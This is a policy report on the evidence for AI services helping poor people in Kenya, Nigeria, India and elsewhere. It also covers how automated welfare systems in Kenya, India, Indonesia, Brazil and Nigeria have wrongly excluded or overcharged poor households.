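AI services have helped some people in Kenya, Nigeria and India, but poorer people have often gained less. In the best field trials, an AI tutor raised test scores in Nigeria, especially among better-off students, while an AI adviser made struggling Kenyan businesses do worse. An assistant for Kenyan clinicians improved their notes but had no clear effect on patients. Seasonal forecasts helped Indian farmers, although the best trial tested a forecast that apparently didn't use AI. Governments mostly report how many people a service reached, which is weak evidence of whether it helped them.

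### Between a good answer and a better life

A poor farmer needs more than a model that gives good advice about maize. More than 80 million Nigerians have no electricity, so charging a phone can take time and money. Data is another expense, and in January 2025 Nigeria's regulator let mobile operators raise their prices by up to 50%. The farmer also has to understand the service, trust it enough to ask, and have the money or land to do what it suggests.

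The table follows 1,000 poor rural women through these steps. The shares are invented, and each applies only to the women who got past the previous step.

| Step | Share who get past it | Women left |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity to charge a phone | 80% | 800 |
| Has a phone she can use | 70% | 560 |
| Can afford the data | 80% | 448 |
| Finds the service in a language she knows | 80% | 358 |
| Can read it or talk to it | 60% | 215 |
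| Trusts it enough to ask | 50% | 108 |
| Gets correct advice | 85% | 91 |
| Has the means to act on it | 40% | 37 |

Only 37 women in 1,000 benefit, even though no single step looks hopeless. Raising the model's accuracy from 85% to 95% would help four more. A voice service that raised the reading step from 60% to 90% would help 18 more, as would a seed grant that raised the last step from 40% to 60%.

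For a richer group in a city, the shares might be 99%, 95%, 95%, 98%, 98%, 60%, 90% and 80%. About 371 people in 1,000 would then benefit, ten times as many, even though the model is almost the same.

The sum leaves out the help people can get when a neighbour with a smartphone asks for them. It also leaves out the harm from wrong advice, which 16 of the 108 women who ask receive. About six of those 16 have the means to act on it. A poor family may find it harder than a rich one to recover from a bad planting decision.

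### Who uses AI now?

Poor Brazilians are much less likely than rich ones to have used generative AI. In the 2025 edition of TIC Domicílios, Brazil's annual household internet survey, 32% of internet users had used it. The share was 69% in class A, the richest group in a Brazilian ranking based on possessions and schooling, and 16% in classes D and E, the poorest. The gap across the whole population is wider, because poor Brazilians are less likely to be online.

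Surveys of internet users can overstate how much of a country's population uses AI. In a 2025 online survey by the market research company GWI, 42% of Kenyan internet users said they had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share of any country surveyed. But Kenya's strategy gives internet penetration as 41%, so the share of all Kenyans who had used ChatGPT would be about 17%. Even that is probably too high, since people who answer online surveys tend to be keen internet users.

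The gender gap in ChatGPT use may have closed worldwide. Chatterji and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that by mid-2025 slightly more than half of the users whose first names suggest a gender had typically female names. This worldwide figure doesn't show that women in rural Bihar are as likely to use ChatGPT as men there. The GSMA reported in 2025 that women in low- and middle-income countries were 14% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

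Internet use can differ widely between regions. In India's 2019–21 family health survey, about 21% of women in Bihar had ever used the internet, compared with 61% in Kerala. AI companies rarely publish usage by state or county, so it is hard to know whether Bihar has since caught up with Kerala.

### An adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues found in Kenya that equal access to AI doesn't guarantee equal benefits (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). They recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and randomly gave half of them a free WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half got International Labour Organization business guides, which hardly anyone used.

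The researchers adapted GPT-4 only through its standing instructions. For example, the instructions steered it towards suggesting a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital when a business owner needed money. Each answer offered three to five practical suggestions.

On average, the adviser had no clear effect on an index of revenue and profit. The table gives the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely businesses differ from one another. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

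| Group | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. The loss is better established, because the interval for the stronger half includes zero.

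This was surprising because AI had helped weaker workers most in earlier experiments. But those experiments gave everyone a narrow task, such as writing a press release, while a business owner has to choose which problem to work on and which advice to take. Both groups of Kenyan owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. The weaker ones were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can easily lose money. The stronger ones picked changes that suited their business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another started selling a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

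Suppose one owner earns 5,000 shillings a month and another earns 30,000. If the first owner's income falls by 10% and the second's rises by 15%, they earn 4,500 and 34,500. Their combined income has risen by 11%, so a ministry that looked only at the total would call the scheme a success.

The explanation based on which advice owners chose is less certain than the main result because it comes from later exploratory analysis. The businesses also reported their own revenue and profit, and the researchers followed them for only about two months after giving them the adviser. The owners were not the poorest Kenyans. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and owned a phone that could run WhatsApp. Someone with less schooling might find it even harder to tell good advice from bad.

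GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might prompt owners for their costs before suggesting a price cut. But a better model won't necessarily fix the problem if owners still choose badly from a long list of plausible ideas. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches may help owners choose. He also said the adviser costs a few dollars per person to run, which would leave some room in the budget for coaches.

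### An assistant for Kenyan clinicians

At Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians judge the AI model's advice, so patients don't need to. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician may be making a serious mistake.

The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At that rate, the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

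A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial randomly assigned 103 of them at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

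Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment was sensible, but it changed the direction of the result, so the estimate deserves some caution.

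The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but expecting an effect that large was optimistic. Most primary care patients recover whether or not their clinician makes a small mistake, so preventing mistakes may barely change the failure rate within two weeks.

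The improvement in clinicians' work was clearer. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the reviewers relied on clinicians' notes, and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition didn't clearly improve.

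Clinicians also often failed to follow good advice in full. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% and partly in 57%. OpenAI, which supplied free computing credits and technical help, calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap". A better model would do little to close that gap if clinicians kept overruling it.

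AI Consult may still be worth having. The model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000, preventing each one costs $8, not counting software development and staff training. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

These were private urban clinics with regular audits of their care. A public clinic in Turkana might gain more, because its clinicians have less support, or it might gain nothing if the internet connection fails. Agweyu and colleagues did not report results by patients' income, so the trial can't show whether poorer patients gained more or less than others.

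### A tutor in Nigerian schools

The most impressive result comes from an after-school English programme in Edo State, southern Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested the programme at nine public schools in Benin City. It offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in mid-2024, in which pairs of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4. Teachers gave the students an opening prompt and kept them on task. The prompts instructed the model to act as a tutor instead of just supplying answers.

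Students who won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Their scores rose by about 0.24 standard deviations in English alone, and by 0.21 in the school's ordinary English exam, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to pass the researchers' test.

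The trial's main weakness is that many students never took the final test. Of the 657 students offered a place, 422 took it (64%), compared with 337 of the 671 in the control group (50%). If the weakest students stayed away in both groups, the trial may understate the benefit, because the control group lost more of them. If good students in the control group didn't bother to come, the trial overstates it. The students who took the test had similar backgrounds in both groups, which reduces the concern, but they may still have differed in motivation.

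Control students also got no extra lessons, so the measured effect reflects both the AI and up to 18 hours of supervised English practice. A teacher with a good textbook might have achieved some of that effect. A future trial could isolate the AI's contribution by giving a third group the same hours with a teacher and no chatbot.

De Simone and colleagues calculate that six weeks produced as much learning as one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, which partly reflects how little students normally learn in a year. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but this assumes that every extra session would help as much as the early ones, which seems very optimistic. A World Bank team has since recomputed the results from the data (World Bank, *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*, 2025). This confirms the arithmetic but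 doesn't make up for the missing tests.

Students from poorer homes gained, but less than better-off students. For many poorer students, the trial was one of their first times using a computer. Students with higher earlier marks gained more than those with lower marks. Girls gained more than boys, though one girls' school that had been doing badly may account for much of that difference. The trial left out students at schools without computer labs, and even in the schools that had them, power cuts and internet failures interrupted the sessions.

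The teachers and the careful prompts may have mattered a lot. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish experiment in which students who relied too heavily on a chatbot could learn less, while prompts designed to protect learning gave better results. A government that offered free chatbot accounts as tutoring, without teachers or careful prompts, shouldn't expect the results from Edo.

### Forecasts for Indian farmers

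Farmers can use a forecast without owning a smartphone or using a chatbot. In Telangana, in southern India, researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would start, about 40 days ahead. Another 100 villages got no forecast, and 50 got insurance instead. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* attributes the forecast, from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, to advances in weather modelling and doesn't mention AI.

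The forecast was for an average monsoon. This was good news for farmers who had expected the rain later, and they increased the land they cultivated by 21%. Farmers who had expected it earlier cut theirs by 22%, and some seem to have turned to other businesses. A forecast can help a family avoid spending money on a crop that might fail.

Overall, household welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, and food consumption per person rose by 7%, or a little under a dollar a month. The gain is small, but sending a forecast is cheap. The estimates for profits are much less certain, partly because floods damaged many crops that season.

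In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI monsoon forecasts to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. A team linked to the University of Chicago produced the forecasts by combining AI weather models from Google and a European forecasting centre with Indian rainfall records. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's progress north, which farmers had not heard about from any other source, according to Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

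In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. This is better evidence than a count of texts, but still weak, because people who answer a government call centre may be unusually keen on government advice, and some would have changed their plans anyway. The Innovation Commission also describes a study in Maharashtra in which forecasts sent by text message did not change farmers' behaviour.

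A fairer test was possible in Odisha because the government's phone system couldn't call everyone. The government randomly chose 57 administrative blocks to get recorded voice calls as well as texts, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, from Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that sends farm advice to phones, describes a survey of 1,007 farmers in those blocks and 1,051 elsewhere. The comparison can show whether calls help farmers who struggle to read, but not whether the forecasts help at all, since both groups got texts.

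In September 2025 PxD said that the programme would likely bring farmers more than $100 for every dollar spent. Such a high ratio is not absurd for something so cheap. If each farmer cost five cents to reach, an average gain of $5 would return $100 per dollar. But the figure is a projection, and measuring the actual return would require a trial that compares farmers who got the AI forecast with similar farmers who got none.

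Many poor rural people were not on the list to receive forecasts by text message. The farmers surveyed in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh were registered with PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays landholding farmers and so would not normally include landless labourers. The texts were in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, which excluded farmers who read only Santali. But farmers talk to one another, so a forecast may reach many people who were not sent the text.

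### Who paid, and did the strategies matter?

| Trial or programme | Who gained | Model | Who paid or supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan businesses | Perhaps stronger businesses; weaker ones lost | GPT-4 | American universities and foundations, and Microsoft |
| Penda clinics | Clinicians' notes improved; the effect on patients is uncertain | GPT-4o | Gates Foundation, with credits from OpenAI |
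| Edo State schools | Students, especially better-off ones | Copilot, running on GPT-4 | World Bank team, with support from the Mastercard Foundation |
| Telangana villages | Farmers who had misjudged the monsoon | Potsdam Institute forecast, apparently not AI | Gates Foundation, British government, World Bank and others |
| India's national forecasts | Not yet clear | AI weather models from Google and Europe | Agriculture ministry sent the texts; University of Chicago team supplied the forecasts |

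National AI strategies had little or nothing to do with the trials. The Kenyan business experiment began almost two years before Kenya published its strategy, and the Edo programme ended more than a year before Nigeria published its own. The Penda trial began a few weeks after Kenya's strategy came out, but Penda had already built the tool, AI Consult. Kenyan authorities approved the research, and the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

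None of the trials used a state-backed model either. Researchers took an American model, wrote instructions suited to Kenya or Nigeria, and gave it to people who could use it. Any of the five governments could afford to do the same. Researchers could not easily have sent out India's forecasts on their own, because only the government had 38.8 million farmers' phone numbers and a system for texting them. That system belongs to the agriculture ministry, not to the IndiaAI Mission.

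### What governments count

Official claims about AI services usually stop near the top of the list of steps that began this section.

| Claim | What it counts | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| More than 700,000 Nigerians reached by AI training | People enrolled in courses of very different lengths | Higher earnings than similar people who missed out |
| More than 100 million interactions with Sarvam's voice agents | Conversations | Callers whose problems were solved faster than before |
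| 38.8 million Indian farmers sent forecasts | Texts | Better harvests or diets than among farmers without the forecast |

Sarvam's figure of a hundred million interactions comes from the company's own website. India's Press Information Bureau repeats it in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) under the heading of a "sovereign" AI system, alongside a claim of up to tenfold returns for businesses that use the agents. The total could represent ten million people who each called ten times, perhaps because their earlier calls didn't help.

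NCAIR's review of Nigeria's progress also lists a government assistant called Service-Wise GPT, AI for monitoring schools in Lagos, and first place in a global ranking of optimism about AI. Optimism may encourage people to try a service, but it is a poor measure of progress. The review's contents list includes scores of initiatives but omits the Edo tutoring trial, which is much better evidence of AI helping Nigerians than most of them.

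User counts matter because a service that nobody uses can't help anyone, and even the best-designed trial in nine schools reaches few children. But a government with more applicants than places can also measure benefits at little extra cost. NCAIR reports that 1.8 million more people are waiting for 3MTT, the Nigerian training scheme. If the ministry filled some of the places by lottery and surveyed all the applicants in the lottery a year later, it would learn how the training affected earnings. Breaking the result down by income would show whether some groups had losses that were not visible in the average, as the weaker Kenyan businesses did.

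### AI in Indonesia's free meals

Officials, not families, would use the AI in Indonesia's free-meals programme, so the plan avoids many of the obstacles that poor people face. The programme began in January 2025 and aims to feed about 83 million people, including schoolchildren, toddlers and pregnant women. According to the draft regulation that Reuters saw, AI would design menus, monitor kitchens and combine health data to give early warning of emergencies. In support, the draft cites the "remarkable efficiency" and lower costs that automation has brought organisations, but these gains are not evidence that automation prevents food poisoning.

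Monitoring hygiene is probably the most useful part, but only if someone acts on the warnings. Suppose there are 20,000 kitchens and 1% of them are unsafe on a given day. Software that catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would produce:

200 × 0.90 = 180 correct warnings

19,800 × 0.05 = 990 false alarms

Only 15% of the warnings would be correct. But if the government had enough inspectors to visit 200 kitchens a day, they would find about 31 unsafe ones by following the warnings and only two by choosing at random. Even with the warnings, about 169 unsafe kitchens would still serve lunch, so hiring more inspectors might prevent more illness than buying better software.

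These figures are invented, but the government could get real ones. It could install the monitoring in a random half of kitchens first, then compare poisoning outbreaks per million meals between the two halves over the following year. Outbreaks are rare and each can affect hundreds of children, so the test would need thousands of kitchens, which a programme this large has. The government should also publish the results by province, because a kitchen in Papua with poor internet and no inspector nearby may get little from a camera that works well in Jakarta.

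## What happens when automated systems decide who gets benefits?

Automated systems have wrongly cut off poor people's food in India and health cover in Indonesia. They have also refused valid claims in Brazil and probably overcharged many poor Kenyans for health insurance. Officials and paper lists make many mistakes too, and auditors in Brazil found that staff wrongly refused claims slightly more often than software did. The harm was most avoidable where governments stopped a benefit before checking the decision.

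### How software reaches a decision

A welfare office usually begins by linking records. Its software looks for the same person in different lists, such as those of food cards, vehicles, taxpayers and deaths. This is easy if every list includes a correct identity number for each person. Otherwise the software compares names, addresses and birth dates, and treats two entries as the same person if these details are similar enough.

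The software then applies a test. Officials may write a fixed rule, such as "no subsidised food for a family with a car". They may use a statistical score, which estimates a family's income from facts such as its roof and its phone. Or they may use machine learning, in which software finds a complicated pattern in many examples, as in face recognition. A threshold, such as a maximum income or a minimum similarity between two photos, then turns the result into a decision.

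| System | Decision | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana (India) | Who keeps a food card | Record matching and fixed rules |
| Poshan Tracker, India | Whether a mother is who she says she is | Machine learning (face recognition) |
| INSS, Brazil | Who gets a pension or other benefit | Mostly fixed rules |
| Means test, Kenya | How much a household pays for health insurance | Statistical score |
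| Unified welfare data, Indonesia | Who gets free health insurance | Ranking of households and a fixed cut-off |
| National Social Register, Nigeria | Who can get cash payments | Community selection and a statistical score |

Only the face recognition is clearly AI, though journalists often use the term for all these systems. Kenya's formula gets its weights from data, but it is a linear regression, a method economists have used to estimate poverty since the 1990s.

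### Fewer wrongful payments, more exclusion errors

An exclusion error is the refusal of a benefit to someone entitled to it. A government can nearly always reduce wrongful payments by making its threshold stricter, but it will then make more exclusion errors.

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 400 are poor and entitled to a payment (all the numbers in this example are invented). The government doesn't know each household's income, so it uses predictions.

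| Predicted monthly income | Poor households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8,000 | 200 | 50 |
| 8,000 to 9,999 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 or more | 100 | 450 |

The government could pay everyone with a predicted income below 10,000, or only those below 8,000.

| Threshold | Poor households paid | Wrongful payments | Exclusion errors | Share of poor households refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
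| 10,000 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 25% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50% |

The stricter threshold prevents 100 wrongful payments and cuts off 100 poor households. A minister could truthfully announce that spending had fallen by 44% and that the share of payments going to the poor had risen from 67% to 80%, even though half of the saving came from poor households.

Better information can reduce both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, but moving the eligibility threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. A government therefore has to decide how many wrongful payments it would accept to avoid refusing one poor family. When the benefit is food, that number should surely be more than one.

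### Guessing incomes in Kenya and Indonesia

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) took over public health insurance in October 2024. Salaried workers contribute 2.75% of their gross pay, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Most Kenyans work informally and have no payslip, so SHA uses a proxy means test, which predicts their income from their answers to questions about their homes, families and possessions.

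SHA ignored reporters who asked how the formula worked. After the ombudsman intervened, it gave them a list of 43 variables but not the weights. Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* explains how the reporters rebuilt the model from a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households and tested it on households they had not used to build it. Of the households in the poorest 40%, the rebuilt model placed 39% in a richer group. It also overestimated the spending of 80% of the very poorest households. The model SHA uses may differ, but errors like these are normal for the method.

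The formula overcharges some families and undercharges others because it predicts the same income for similar families. Suppose two families give identical answers, but one earns 10,000 shillings a month and the other 30,000. The formula predicts about 20,000 for both, so each pays 550 shillings. The poorer family should pay 300 and the richer one 825.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to misclassify poor households if they had electricity, a head who had finished secondary school, or mostly female members. A young farmhand in Meru told government surveyors that she ate less than she would like. The model estimated her income at nearly double the true figure, partly because she had finished secondary school.

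The government apparently knew it was choosing between errors. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told reporters for Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) that officials preferred to assess rich households correctly, even if poor ones paid too much. He reasoned that an overcharged poor person can appeal, but an undercharged rich person will never complain.

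The strength of that argument depends on how well the appeals work. Kenyans can appeal by dialling *147# on a basic phone without internet access, according to K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone*. This is better than making them travel to an office, but the guide gives the menu options in English, and someone who speaks only Turkana or can't read would need help. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed through the automated line and was rejected without being given a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

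Consultants from IDinsight warned officials before the launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They said the survey was out of date and had very few data points from the poorest areas. They proposed changes they expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. When Lighthouse Reports tested the changes, correct classifications fell from 54% to 47%. The test may be unfair to the consultants because it used the old survey, and they had collected some newer data.

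SHA replies that it assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). This doesn't answer the criticism, because a charge of 850 shillings implies an income of about 31,000, which would be far too high an estimate for many poor families. SHA could make a stronger case by pointing out that 45% of informal households are now charged 300 to 500 shillings, whereas the previous insurer charged informal workers a flat 500.

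President William Ruto said in November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with SHA. But Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026) notes that registration is not the same as active cover, and cites an SHA report of only 4.78 million active contributors in March. SHA then had 4.2 million salaried members and 12.6 million members in informal work. If all the salaried members were paying, fewer than 5% of the informal workers were. High charges are one likely reason, though many informal workers also stopped paying under the old scheme.

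Indonesia's government pays health insurance premiums for about 98 million people. In a normal month, it removes about a million of them from the scheme as it updates its records. On 1 February 2026, it removed 11 million, according to the finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa (ANTARA News (2026)).

The government had begun using a new database that sorts households into ten equal groups from poorest to richest, and the government subsidises only the poorest five. *11 Million PBI JKN Participants Deactivated in Early 2026, Here's Why* (Muhamad, 2026) reports that, according to Statistics Indonesia, 96.59% of those removed had changed income bracket. *Questioning the government's health commitment to the poor* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) instead says that they were missing from the new database. Either way, ten million more people than usual can't have become richer in one month, so the change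 of database probably explains most of the jump.

Many patients found out that they had lost their subsidised health insurance only when they reached a clinic, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada. Those removed included 120,000 people with illnesses that are very expensive to treat, such as kidney failure (Pratiwi (2026), in *Di Balik Penonaktifan Peserta PBI BPJS Kesehatan*). The Indonesian Institute's *Dinamika Penonaktifan Kepesertaan Penerima Bantuan Iuran BPJS Kesehatan Tahun 2026 dan Implikasinya* (2026) identifies a gap in the assessment, because a family's possessions and income group are a poor guide to how much it spends on dialysis. A patient could be just above the cut-off and still be unable to afford treatment.

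The government then automatically reinstated 106,153 chronically ill people, according to ANTARA News' *Govt reactivates 42,000 state health insurance participants*. About 42,000 others had their cover restored. People could apply at local social affairs offices, where they could explain their case aloud. The 42,000 are only 0.4% of those removed, but that low share doesn't show that the other decisions were correct, because healthy people may not discover they have lost cover until they fall ill.

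The ministry also sent more than 30,000 field workers to check the 11 million people, about 370 per worker. These checks were sensible but would have been more useful in January.

### Mistaken identity in India

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, has mistaken some people for others. Police first used it to identify criminals, and the state government later used it to find families it considered too well off for subsidised food. The software matched Syed Ali, a late rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, a car owner, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the investigation. Officials accepted the match and stopped the rickshaw puller's widow from getting subsidised food.

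Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. It initially described all of them as fraudulent and counted the cancellations as savings. People can hardly appeal when they don't know why their food has stopped.

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check all the cancelled ration cards in the field. Telangana had used 17 criteria to cancel them, and the petitioner's lawyer said the state had given nobody a hearing (Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*). In Hyderabad alone, officials planned to recheck about 163,000 cases in 15 days (Siasat.com's *Hyderabad*), which would have meant almost 11,000 checks a day.

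Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that the state had processed about 206,000 requests for a recheck by July 2022 and accepted about 15,500 (7.5%). Officials upheld most of the cancellations they reviewed, but if 7.5% of all 1.9 million cancellations were wrong, more than 140,000 households would have wrongly lost their cards. The true share could be higher or lower, because people who asked for a recheck may have had unusually strong cases, while some of the poorest may not have known they could ask.

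Winning in court did not bring food quickly either. Two women still had to wait for new ration cards after Telangana's High Court found them eligible in November 2023, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. In January 2024, the state was using the same technology to process new applications (South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024)).

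Since July 2025, India's national nutrition programme has required pregnant women and nursing mothers to pass a face scan before they can collect food from local childcare centres. The Poshan Tracker app compares a new photo with the one in Aadhaar, the biometric identity system. The Aadhaar photo may be years old, and pregnancy, illness and age all change faces. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a health worker who spent ten minutes asking a woman to wipe off sweat, remove her headscarf and stand in better light.

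Nobody has published a reliable count of the women refused. According to a summary of Decode's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, authentication failures kept nearly half of eligible people from their rations. That seems too high. In ministry figures for December 2025, 52.68% of children in the scheme had received their benefits, but late deliveries and poor record-keeping, rather than failed authentication, could explain why some of the others had not. The ministry's figures are also inconsistent, since it reported serving 27.9 million of 47.3 million children, which is 59% (Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme*).

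By June 2026 nearly 98% of beneficiaries had completed the identity checks, up from about 77% the previous August. The ministry gave no data on how many people had received food late or not at all because of technical failures, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). A woman who passes the face check once may still fail it the next time she needs food.

Some children are excluded before they reach the facial scan. Decode's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old in Jharkhand who goes to her village preschool every day but is missing from the app because it doesn't accept the birth certificate her family got from a private hospital. The local worker can see the child and speak to her parents in their own language. The family needs that worker to have the authority to overrule the app.

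### Missing records in Brazil and Nigeria

Brazil's social security agency, INSS, uses software to check claims against its databases, including a national record of people's jobs and contributions. The software handled 2.2 million claims in 2023, 70% more than the year before, according to Anota Manaus. Auditors at the TCU, the federal audit court, estimated that 10.94% of automatic refusals between January and May 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.20% of refusals by staff in 2023.

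Imenes (2025) adds these two rates to get 24.14%, but they are shares of different groups, so the overall rate must lie between them. The TCU also found inconsistencies that could lead to a wrong refusal in another 28.64% of the automatic cases it examined, so the software's real error rate could be much higher than 10.94%.

Even a lower error rate can mean more people wrongly refused. CGU, the federal comptroller's office, linked automatic analysis to a rise in the share of claims that INSS refused. Suppose staff would refuse 400 of 1,000 claims and the software refuses 550:

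400 × 13.20% ≈ 53 people wrongly refused by staff

550 × 10.94% ≈ 60 people wrongly refused by software

INSS's internal auditors traced 110 of the 261 automatic refusals they examined to conflicts between the claimant's answers on the form and the attached documents or the agency's own records. A member of staff might have asked what the claimant meant. The auditors blamed poor communication with users, which is likely to be worse for people who have difficulty reading or speak Portuguese as a second language. In 2023 federal public defenders complained that INSS would not reopen wrong automatic refusals and that people had to wait 30 days before applying again.

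In Nigeria, the larger problem is that poor people may not be on the National Social Register. Officials first choose the poorest areas, then ask communities to name poor households, then apply a proxy means test (ANEEJ's *How the National Social Register is Built* (2020)). Community meetings let people argue their case in Hausa or Tiv. But according to the World Bank, the register covered only about 25% of Nigerians in 2022, and only about 20% of those listed lived in urban areas. About half of Nigerians live in towns and cities, so the register probably missed many of the urban poor.

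Requiring a national identity number could have made this much worse. At the end of 2022, only 0.10% of the 9.67 million people in the register's cash-transfer project had one, against a target of 20% (Nairametrics' *Cash transfer* (2023)). About 40% of all Nigerians had one. If the government had made the number compulsory then, it would have excluded almost everyone the project was supposed to help.

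Nigeria also shows that identifying poor people doesn't ensure that they get most of the money. The World Bank calculated that 56% of people receiving social benefits were poor, but they got only 44% of the money (APA News' *World Bank says only 44% of social benefits reach poor Nigerians*). One reason is that most programmes pay a fixed amount per household, and poor households tend to be larger. The government could increase poor people's share by paying per person, which wouldn't require new software to predict who is poor.

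### Are the older methods any better?

Governments have a reasonable case for automation. India's Press Information Bureau says that childcare workers kept 11 registers by hand before the Poshan Tracker app, and that the app prevents theft and removes beneficiaries who don't exist. A clerk with a paper list can also demand a bribe or add a relative's name.

Older ways of finding the poor have large errors too. A review for the Church of Sweden compared programmes aimed at the poorest 25% or less of their intended groups. Brazil's Bolsa Família, which uses a simple means test, did best but still missed 44% of the people it was meant for. A Rwandan programme using community selection missed 97%, and a Guatemalan one using a proxy means test missed 96%. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues found exclusion errors and mistrust in an earlier Kenyan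 health scheme for the poor, which relied partly on under-resourced community health workers.

The best evidence for automation comes from Andhra Pradesh in southern India, before Telangana split from it in 2014. The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the government to introduce biometric payment cards in randomly chosen areas. Workers on a public employment scheme got their wages faster, and the share of money that went missing fell by about 40%. Officials still paid people without a card.

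The same economists later studied Jharkhand, where the government made biometric checks compulsory for subsidised food. Theft did not clearly fall, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their food card lost about 10% of their benefits on average. The technology was similar in both states, so the different results probably depended partly on whether people could still get help when it failed.

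Evidence on speed is weaker. The TCU found that INSS's automation had only partly met its aims, which included shorter queues (Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026)). Automation can also reach people whom older lists missed. During the pandemic, Nigeria's government used satellite images to find poor urban neighbourhoods for a new emergency register. This use is promising because a family left out by mistake loses no existing support, whereas a mistake in Telangana took away food that a family depended on.

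### Notice, review and appeal

None of the national AI strategies gives people the right to challenge automated decisions about their benefits, because the strategies are not binding law. The data protection laws offer more protection, but they leave large gaps.

| Country | Relevant right | Weakness in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | To ask for a review of a fully automated decision | The law doesn't require a human reviewer |
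| Kenya | To be told of a fully automated decision and ask for a new one that isn't | SHA's appeal line is itself automated |
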